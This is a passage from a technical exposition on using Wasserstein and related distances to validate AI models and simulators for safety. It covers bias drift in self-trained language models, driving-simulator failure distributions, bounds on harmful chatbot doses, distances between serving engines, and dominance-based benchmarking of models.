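Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, used an entropic $W_2$ to choose settings for generating synthetic text. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, the openings of professional biographies and compared the embeddings of its continuations with those of the human originals. They also measured whether the model strayed further from the opening than the human writer did:

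$$\Delta W = W_2(\text{model continuations}, \text{openings}) - W_2(\text{human continuations}, \text{openings}).$$

At low temperatures, which make the model's choice of words more predictable, $\Delta W$ was negative, so the model stayed too close to the opening. At the highest temperature, 1.2, $\Delta W$ was positive for longer openings. The continuations were closest to human text at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. Proskurina and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.9 and openings of 30 tokens as the best compromise between similarity to human text and variety of vocabulary.

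The researchers then trained the model on its own biographies for five rounds, generating new ones each time. To measure bias, they had the model choose between two professions for each of a set of human-written biographies and compared its accuracy for men and women. The typical gap across 28 professions rose from 13.2 to 19.4 percentage points. When they prompted the model with three example biographies instead of an opening, the gap peaked at 18.8 points in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. But by then the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test had fallen from 42% to 25%, no better than guessing.

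The gender gap grew even though the chosen settings matched human text well in the embedding space. The study reports no Wasserstein distances for the later rounds, so it doesn't show whether the distance would have given a warning.

Testers could easily miss such a change if they compute one distance over all the biographies. Suppose 1% of the biographies, all about nurses, switch from "he" to "she", and each switch moves the embedding by 0.1. This adds at most 0.001 to $W_1$. Among nurses alone, who make up one in 28 biographies, the same change can add up to 0.028. Testers who care about gender and profession should therefore compute a separate distance for each profession, or add a penalty for differing labels to the ground cost, as suggested earlier for reversed instructions.

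### The case for Wasserstein in model validation

Engineers were using Wasserstein distances to validate models of physical systems before any of these studies of language models. Halder and Bhattacharya (2014) consider a system whose starting state and parameters are uncertain. They propagate the uncertainty through a mathematical model to predict a distribution of outputs, then compare it with the measured distribution at each time they have data for. Comparing single runs would be misleading because noise can make two runs of the same system differ.

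Halder and Bhattacharya set five requirements for a validation measure. It should be a metric, and it should depend only on the difference between the shapes of the two distributions. It should work when the distributions cover different ranges, and when the two samples differ in size, since experiments often cost more than simulations. Its estimates should also approach the true value quickly as the samples grow. They choose $W_2$ with straight-line distance as the ground metric.

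Their main argument against KL uses two bell curves with the same spread but different means. In one dimension, with means $m$ apart and a standard deviation of $\sigma$,

$$W_2 = m, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{m^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If a model's predicted positions are on average one metre off, $W_2$ is one metre whatever the spread, while KL is 0.5 if the standard deviation is one metre and 50 if it is 10 centimetres. An engineer who wants to know the size of the error will prefer $W_2$. KL is more useful for judging how easily the error could be detected from data, because a one-metre error is easier to detect when there is less noise.

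Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. It compares a lopsided distribution with its mirror image, which has the same entropy but a different shape. This shows that comparing entropies is a bad test, but it isn't an argument against KL, which is about 3.05 between these two distributions rather than zero.

The requirement of fast convergence is also hard for $W_2$ to meet when a system has many outputs, because the sampling error then shrinks very slowly. Comparing outputs separately at each moment can also miss how they are connected over time. Suppose half of all cars stay in the left lane and half in the right. A model in which half the cars start in each lane and every car changes lanes every second has the same distribution at every moment, but its traffic is far more dangerous. Comparing whole trajectories would reveal the difference.

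### Driving simulators and generated scenarios

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested whether two general-purpose driving simulators can together predict failures in a more specialized one. They ran three lane-keeping neural networks in the simulators BeamNG and Udacity. Their reference was a "digital twin", a simulator that closely models a particular vehicle, in this case a 1:16-scale electric car.

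Biagiola and colleagues first compared the networks' steering errors on fixed sets of images. Each steering error is a single number, so $W_1$ is in units of steering. They report that the errors in the two simulators combined were statistically indistinguishable from those in the digital twin. A confidence interval for the distance would show how large a difference is still consistent with the data.

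They then sorted roads into a grid by the number of turns and the sharpness of the curves, and recorded how often the car left its lane in each cell. The product of the two simulators' failure probabilities, which is high only where the car often fails in both, correlated highly with the failure probability in the digital twin.

Failure distributions can differ even when the correlation is high. Suppose the failure probability is 0.2 on gentle roads and 0.6 on sharp ones in all three simulators. The product of two simulators' probabilities is 0.04 on gentle roads and 0.36 on sharp ones. The correlation is perfect, but the product is too low for both kinds of road. If both kinds are equally common, the product also puts 90% of failures on sharp roads, when the true share is 75%. With a ground distance of 1 between gentle and sharp roads, $W_1$ between the two failure distributions is 0.15.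 The roads in the study came from a search for dangerous cases, so a tester who wanted true failure distributions would also need to weight the roads by how common they are.

In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* (2022), de Gelder, Hof and colleagues developed a Wasserstein-based measure of how well generated scenarios represent real ones, for use in tests based on recorded traffic. They describe each recorded scenario by measurements such as a vehicle's speed at many moments, compress these into a few numbers, estimate the distribution of those numbers and draw new scenarios from it. The measure also helps them decide how many numbers to keep, since too few would oversimplify the traffic and too many would make the distribution hard to estimate.

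They chose the Wasserstein distance because it can be computed from the two sets of scenarios alone, whereas the alternatives they considered require estimating a density and integrating it over many dimensions.

The distance can also compare several quantities at once. As de Gelder and colleagues point out, earlier researchers had compared vehicle speeds and the gaps between vehicles separately, which can miss how the two are related. Suppose half of the real scenarios have fast cars with long gaps and half have slow cars with short gaps, while half of the generated scenarios have fast cars with short gaps and half have slow cars with long gaps. The speeds and the gaps each match, so both separate distances are zero. If the distance between slow and fast is 1, and so is the distance between short and long, the joint $W_1$ is 1.

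How much each change adds to the distance again depends on the tester's choices. A speed recorded at 50 moments would count 50 times and the lane width only once, so de Gelder and colleagues weight the measurements before compressing them. A generator that only replays the recordings it was built from is at a distance of zero from them, so a fair test needs recordings that were not used to build it.

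### Crash categories without an order

The CrashSim study of October 2026 compares crash categories with total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of a Wasserstein distance. This makes sense if the categories have no natural order, because nobody can say without further assumptions whether a rear-end collision is closer to a sideswipe or to a head-on crash. If the categories were numbered, $W_1$ would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbering, as with the prompt rewrites discussed earlier.

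Jensen–Shannon divergence adds information about missing categories. Suppose the real shares of four crash types are (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). One simulator produces (0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05), and another produces (0.55, 0.30, 0.15, 0), so it never generates the rarest type. TV is 0.05 for both, but Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.0016 for the first and 0.018 for the second, which is 11 times as large.

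A Wasserstein distance would become useful if the tester had a good reason to treat some crash types as closer than others, for example because their average injury severity is similar. A simulator that replaced head-on crashes with minor scrapes would then be further from reality than one that replaced them with equally severe side impacts, although the total variation distance could be the same for both.

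## What a distance says about safety

A small Wasserstein distance is reassuring only if nearby outcomes do similar amounts of harm, because the distance then limits how much the average harm can change. This limit is weaker, and can disappear, if harm jumps suddenly between nearby outcomes.

### Harm that changes gradually

Let $h(i)$ be the harm done by outcome $i$, and suppose that harm changes by at most $L$ per unit of ground distance, so that $|h(i) - h(j)| \le L\,d(i,j)$. Multiplying the scores in the dual formula by $L$ gives

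$$\Big|\sum_i h(i)\big(P(i)-Q(i)\big)\Big| \le L\,W_1(P,Q).$$

Suppose a medical chatbot recommends doses of a drug, and an extra gram adds at most 2 points of harm. If an update moves the distribution of doses by $W_1 = 0.01$ grams, the average harm changes by at most 0.02 points.

For failure distributions, the bound covers the average harm per failure. The harm per run also depends on the failure rates $r_P$ and $r_Q$. If $H_P$ and $H_Q$ are the average harms per failure, then

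$$|r_P H_P - r_Q H_Q| \le r_P\,L\,W_1(P,Q) + |r_P - r_Q|\,H_Q.$$

The weak point of the guarantee is $L$, because comparing pairs of outcomes shows only that $L$ is at least as large as the steepest change observed so far. A single pair with a steeper change breaks the guarantee.

### Harm with a sharp threshold

Now suppose that doses below 4 grams are harmless and doses of 4 grams or more are harmful. The original chatbot always recommends 3.99 grams and the updated one always recommends 4.00. $W_1$ is only 0.01 grams, but the probability of a harmful dose has risen from 0 to 1. If doses come in steps of 0.01 grams, $L$ is 100 per gram and the bound is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, which is correct but uninformative because a probability can never change by more than 1.

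A weaker bound works for any harmful region $A$. Let $A_m$ be the region widened by $m$, meaning every outcome within a distance $m$ of $A$. For any $m > 0$,

$$Q(A) \le P(A_m) + \frac{W_1(P,Q)}{m}.$$

To prove this, trace where the optimal plan gets the probability that it delivers to $A$. At most $P(A_m)$ of it starts inside the widened region. The rest travels more than $m$. Moving an amount $q$ that far costs at least $qm$, so $q$ cannot exceed $W_1/m$. (This last step is Markov's inequality.)

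With $W_1 = 0.01$ and $m = 0.5$, the second term is 0.02. If 3% of the original chatbot's doses are 3.5 grams or more, at most 5% of the updated chatbot's doses are harmful. The bound holds for every value of $m$, so the tester can try several and use the lowest result.

| $m$ (grams) | Original doses within $m$ of the harmful region | $W_1/m$ | Largest possible share of harmful doses |
|---|---|---|---|
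| 0.2 | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | 8% | 1% | 9% |

When the original chatbot always recommends 3.99 grams, the bound is at least 100% for every $m$, so it gives no false reassurance.

However, the bound is too loose for very rare harms. If the developer tolerates one harmful dose in 100,000, then with $m = 0.5$ the distance must be below 0.000005 grams. If the doses have a standard deviation of half a gram, the sampling noise would be more than 100 times that limit even with a million replies from each model.

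A higher order can tighten the bound, because the amount that travels more than $m$ is at most $(W_p/m)^p$. For example, if $W_2$ is 0.02 grams, the second term falls to $0.04^2 = 0.0016$. But a tester who already knows which doses are harmful should count them directly. The bound is more useful when the harmful region is uncertain, because it holds for every region.

### Cliff sets

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) uses the term "cliff sets" for groups of tasks on which an AI system's performance collapses and which a small shift in the mix of tasks can reach. The paper considers adding any task that the system fails to the mix, with a share $\eta$. The total variation distance between the old and new mixes is then at most $\eta$, and the system fails at least a share $\eta$ of the time. If a standard tolerates a failure rate of $\delta$, the system violates it whenever $\eta$ is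 above $\delta$.

The theorem requires a shift larger than the tolerated failure rate, so Majumdar overstates it in concluding that arbitrarily small shifts can invalidate a claim of general competence. If a system never fails on the original mix and the standard tolerates 5% failures, a shift of 4% in total variation cannot push its failure rate above that limit. But a system that already fails 4.9% of the time has almost no margin.

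The objection is more serious for $W_1$, because tolerating a few failures may not help. In the dose example, a shift of 0.01 grams made every recommendation harmful. The danger depends on $P(A_m)$, the probability that an output falls just short of being harmful.

If the tester knows the threshold at which an output becomes harmful, a better ground cost can account for it. Suppose the tester adds 1 gram to the ground cost of any move across the 4-gram threshold. The move from 3.99 to 4.00 grams then has a ground cost of 1.01 grams, and a $W_1$ of 0.01 guarantees that the probability of a harmful dose has changed by at most 0.01.

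The ground cost can include a penalty for crossing a threshold only if someone has found that threshold. Raising the cost of every short move as a precaution brings $W_1$ closer to a multiple of total variation, which ignores similarity. No ground cost reveals failures on tasks that the tests left out, so a safety claim must still specify the mix of tasks, as Majumdar argues.

### The case for total variation

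If a test scores every output between 0 and 1, the average scores of two models differ by at most their total variation distance (TV), even if the test gives nearby outputs very different scores. This is because a transport plan can leave $1-\mathrm{TV}$ of the probability in place, and the score of the rest changes by at most 1.

Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, give this as a reason to measure TV between language models. They want to know whether two services that run the same model produce the same distribution of replies. Listing all possible replies is out of the question, but TV is also an average over replies $x$ drawn from one model:

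$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\Big)\Big].$$

Each term is between 0 and 1, so about 740 replies are enough to keep the error within 0.05 with 95% probability, however long the replies are. The tester needs each reply's probability under both models, which is the product of its token probabilities.

The number of queries therefore depends on what the service reveals. In the table, $n$ is the length of a reply in tokens, $K$ is the largest number of possible next tokens, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $\sigma$ is the relative noise in the probabilities. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

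| What the tester can obtain for any partial reply | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Exact next-token probabilities | $n/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Noisy next-token probabilities | $(n+n^2\sigma^2)/\varepsilon^2$ |
| One sampled next token | $n^2K/\varepsilon^2$ |

Price and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the first row by more than a constant factor. Even for the last row, a collection of finished replies is not enough, because the tester must be able to submit any partial reply and sample the next token repeatedly. In a synthetic test with an error of 0.05, testing with this kind of access took about 600 times as many queries as testing with exact probabilities.

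Price and colleagues ran the small language model Qwen3-0.6B with identical weights on two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. At every step, each program chose from its 20 most probable tokens. For 500-token replies to a request for a story, the total variation distance (TV) between the two programs' outputs was 0.586. About half of this came from replies containing a token that one program could produce and the other could not.

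The result depended heavily on the settings. TV was 0.86 when the programs chose from five tokens and 0.45 when they chose from 100. It was 0.37 for a coding prompt. Recalculating the probabilities of the same replies in batches of 256 instead of 512 lowered the estimate from 0.586 to 0.363. Price and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the reply length, the token limit and the serving configuration with every distance.

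A TV of 0.586 means that the rates of harmful replies could differ by up to 59 percentage points. The true difference between two programs running the same weights is probably far smaller, because most of the changes are likely to be in wording. TV counts a synonym as heavily as a reversed instruction, and small differences accumulate over a long reply.

The paper's appendix on the choice of distance compares TV with KL but not with Wasserstein distances. According to the appendix, KL has the drawback that it can be infinite, but it can be added up token by token and can still distinguish between large differences when TV is already close to 1.

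The choice between TV and $W_1$ depends on whether the tester can justify a value of $L$. If harm ranges from 0 to $H$, the average harm changes by at most $H \times \mathrm{TV}$ and also by at most $L\,W_1$. A tester who trusts $L$ can compute both bounds and use the smaller one.

### Which model is better?

The Wasserstein distance is never negative, so it doesn't show whether failures became more or less severe. If every failure falls from severity 8 to severity 3, $W_1$ is 5, the same as if every failure had risen from 3 to 8. A developer who blocks every update with a distance above 1 will also block large improvements.

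On a severity scale, the tester can split $W_1$ into $U$, the part from increases in severity, and $D$, the part from decreases. Then $W_1 = U + D$, and the average severity changes by $U - D$. If $W_1$ is 0.3 and the average rises by 0.1, increases account for 0.2 and decreases for 0.1.

Stochastic dominance is a stricter way to compare two models. When higher scores are better, model A dominates model B in the first order if, for every threshold, A is at least as likely as B to score above it. A dominates B in the second order if the average of A's worst 1% of scores is at least as high as the average of B's worst 1%, and the same holds for every other percentage.

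For example, suppose a steady model scores 5, 5, 5 and 5 on four tasks, and an erratic one scores 1, 4, 6 and 7. Neither dominates in the first order, because the steady model's two lowest scores are higher than the erratic model's but its two highest are lower. The steady model dominates in the second order, because it has the higher average whether we count only the worst score, the worst two, the worst three or all four.

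Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, use a Wasserstein distance to measure how close one model comes to dominating another. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the two models' scores, sorted from lowest to highest. With equally many scores, the first-order violation ratio for A is

$$\frac{\sum_k \max(0,\,b_k-a_k)^2}{\sum_k (b_k-a_k)^2}.$$

The denominator is $W_2^2$ times the number of scores. The ratio is 0 if A dominates and 1 if B does. For the steady model it is $(1+4)/(16+1+1+4) \approx 0.23$. When two models have almost the same scores, both sums are close to zero and chance largely determines the ratio, so it helps to report $W_2$ as well.

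In one experiment, Nitsure and colleagues compared the toxicity of five open models from 2023. Each model wrote ten continuations for each of about 20,000 prompts, half of which were toxic. An automatic classifier scored the text for six problems, such as insults and threats. The researchers combined these scores and ranked the models by their average violation ratio against the others.

| Model | Rank, continuation only | Rank, prompt and continuation |
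|---|---|---|
| MPT 30B | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 4 |
| Falcon 40B | 4 | 2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 | 5 |

First- and second-order dominance gave the same ranking. Within the Llama family, larger models were more toxic. Falcon's move from fourth to second shows that the ranking also depends on which text the classifier scores. Unlike the ranks, a distance would show how large the differences between models are.

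The second experiment tested how well 12 models followed 5,000 instructions. Flan-T5 ranked near the bottom under both kinds of dominance but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure. A win rate measures how often a model loses but not how badly, so it can hide a model's worst failures.

Combining several measures into one score can also hide failures. Suppose model X is both helpful and harmless on half of its prompts and neither on the rest, while model Y is only helpful on half and only harmless on the other half. The models look the same on each measure separately, but X fails completely on half of its prompts and Y never does.

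Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, handle this with a one-sided transport cost. X dominates Y if a transport plan can pair their outputs so that X's is at least as good on every measure. The test is whether

$$\min_\pi \sum_{x,y}\pi(x,y)\sum_k g(y_k-x_k)$$

equals zero, where $g$ is zero unless its argument is positive. (The paper is inconsistent about the sign, but this version is the right one for testing whether X dominates.) In the example, X's complete failures have to be paired with outputs of Y that are better on one measure, so the minimum is above zero.

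Rioux and colleagues computed a smoothed version with the Sinkhorn algorithm and divided it by the corresponding two-sided cost. They ranked 12 models on nine measures of text quality, and their ranking agreed more closely with ChatGPT's judgements than rankings based on combined scores did. Because of the smoothing, the ratio can rank models but doesn't measure how badly dominance fails. With their settings, a model that is always exactly one point better on every measure gets 0.43 instead of 0.

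### From simulation to a real robot

*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) uses a bound on $W_1$ to keep robots safe when they move from simulation to the real world. Each robot learns entirely in simulation and has to keep its expected cost, such as the cost of collisions, within a budget. The usual method, domain randomization, varies the simulator's physical properties during training, but the average cost across these simulators can still be lower than the real cost.

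As and colleagues prove that

$$\text{real cost} \le \text{simulated cost} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\overline{W}_1.$$

Here $\overline{W}_1$ is the average distance between the simulated and real distributions of the robot's next state, over the situations it meets in simulation. As before, $\gamma$ discounts later costs. An error at one step puts the robot in a slightly different state, which changes its future cost by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and these changes add up over time. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1$, an average distance of 0.01 per step means the real cost can be at most 0.99 higher than the simulated cost.

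A small distance therefore does not guarantee that a robot will stay within its budget. In one of the paper's examples, an action leads to a costly state with probability $0.5+\varepsilon$ in simulation and $0.5+2\varepsilon$ in reality. The distance is only $\varepsilon$, but a robot that uses its whole budget in simulation will exceed it in reality.

SPiDR leaves a margin by adding a penalty to the simulated cost. It cannot compute $W_1$ without data from the real robot, so it substitutes the variance of several simulators' predictions of the next state. The robot learns to avoid situations in which these predictions differ.

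As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a small race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. SPiDR met the safety constraint on both real robots. Domain randomization met it in simulation but clearly violated it in reality. On the Go1, SPiDR completed all of its trials, while a rival method called RAMU completed only 12% and fell in the rest.

These results support the penalty, but they don't test the Wasserstein bound directly, because As and colleagues never measured $W_1$ between simulation and reality. The guarantee requires the penalty to be at least as large as the bound's second term. They show that it can be if, among other conditions, the real robot behaves much like the average simulator. If every simulator omits the same physical effect, their predictions can agree and all be wrong. In a simulated racing test where the training simulator missed relevant effects, SPiDR was still the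 only method to meet the constraint, though one test cannot rule out the problem.

### What a report should state

A reader cannot check a safety claim from the distance alone. For the vision model fine-tuned from $P$ to $Q_2$, with the same number of photographs at each darkness level, a useful report might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Ground cost | Number of darkness levels between two photographs, chosen before testing |
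| Distance, order and units | $W_1 = 1.2$ darkness levels, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Failure rates | 2% before fine-tuning (100 of 5,000), 1% after (100 of 10,000) |
| Noise baseline | About 0.12 levels between identical models; permutation p-value below 0.001 |
| Largest moves | Up to 0.4 of the probability from level 3 to level 0 |

To find the largest moves, the tester sorts the entries of the transport plan by their contribution to the total, $\pi(i,j)\,d(i,j)^p$. Since several plans can be optimal, the tester should also compute the smallest and largest amounts that an optimal plan can send along each important route. In this example, the amount sent directly from level 3 to level 0 can range from 0.1 to 0.4, but level 0 gains 0.4 in every plan.

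The tester should then look at actual failures at both ends of the largest moves. Here, fine-tuning halved the overall failure rate, but the model now fails on 2% of undarkened photographs, where it never failed before. Whether this change is acceptable depends on how the model will be used.
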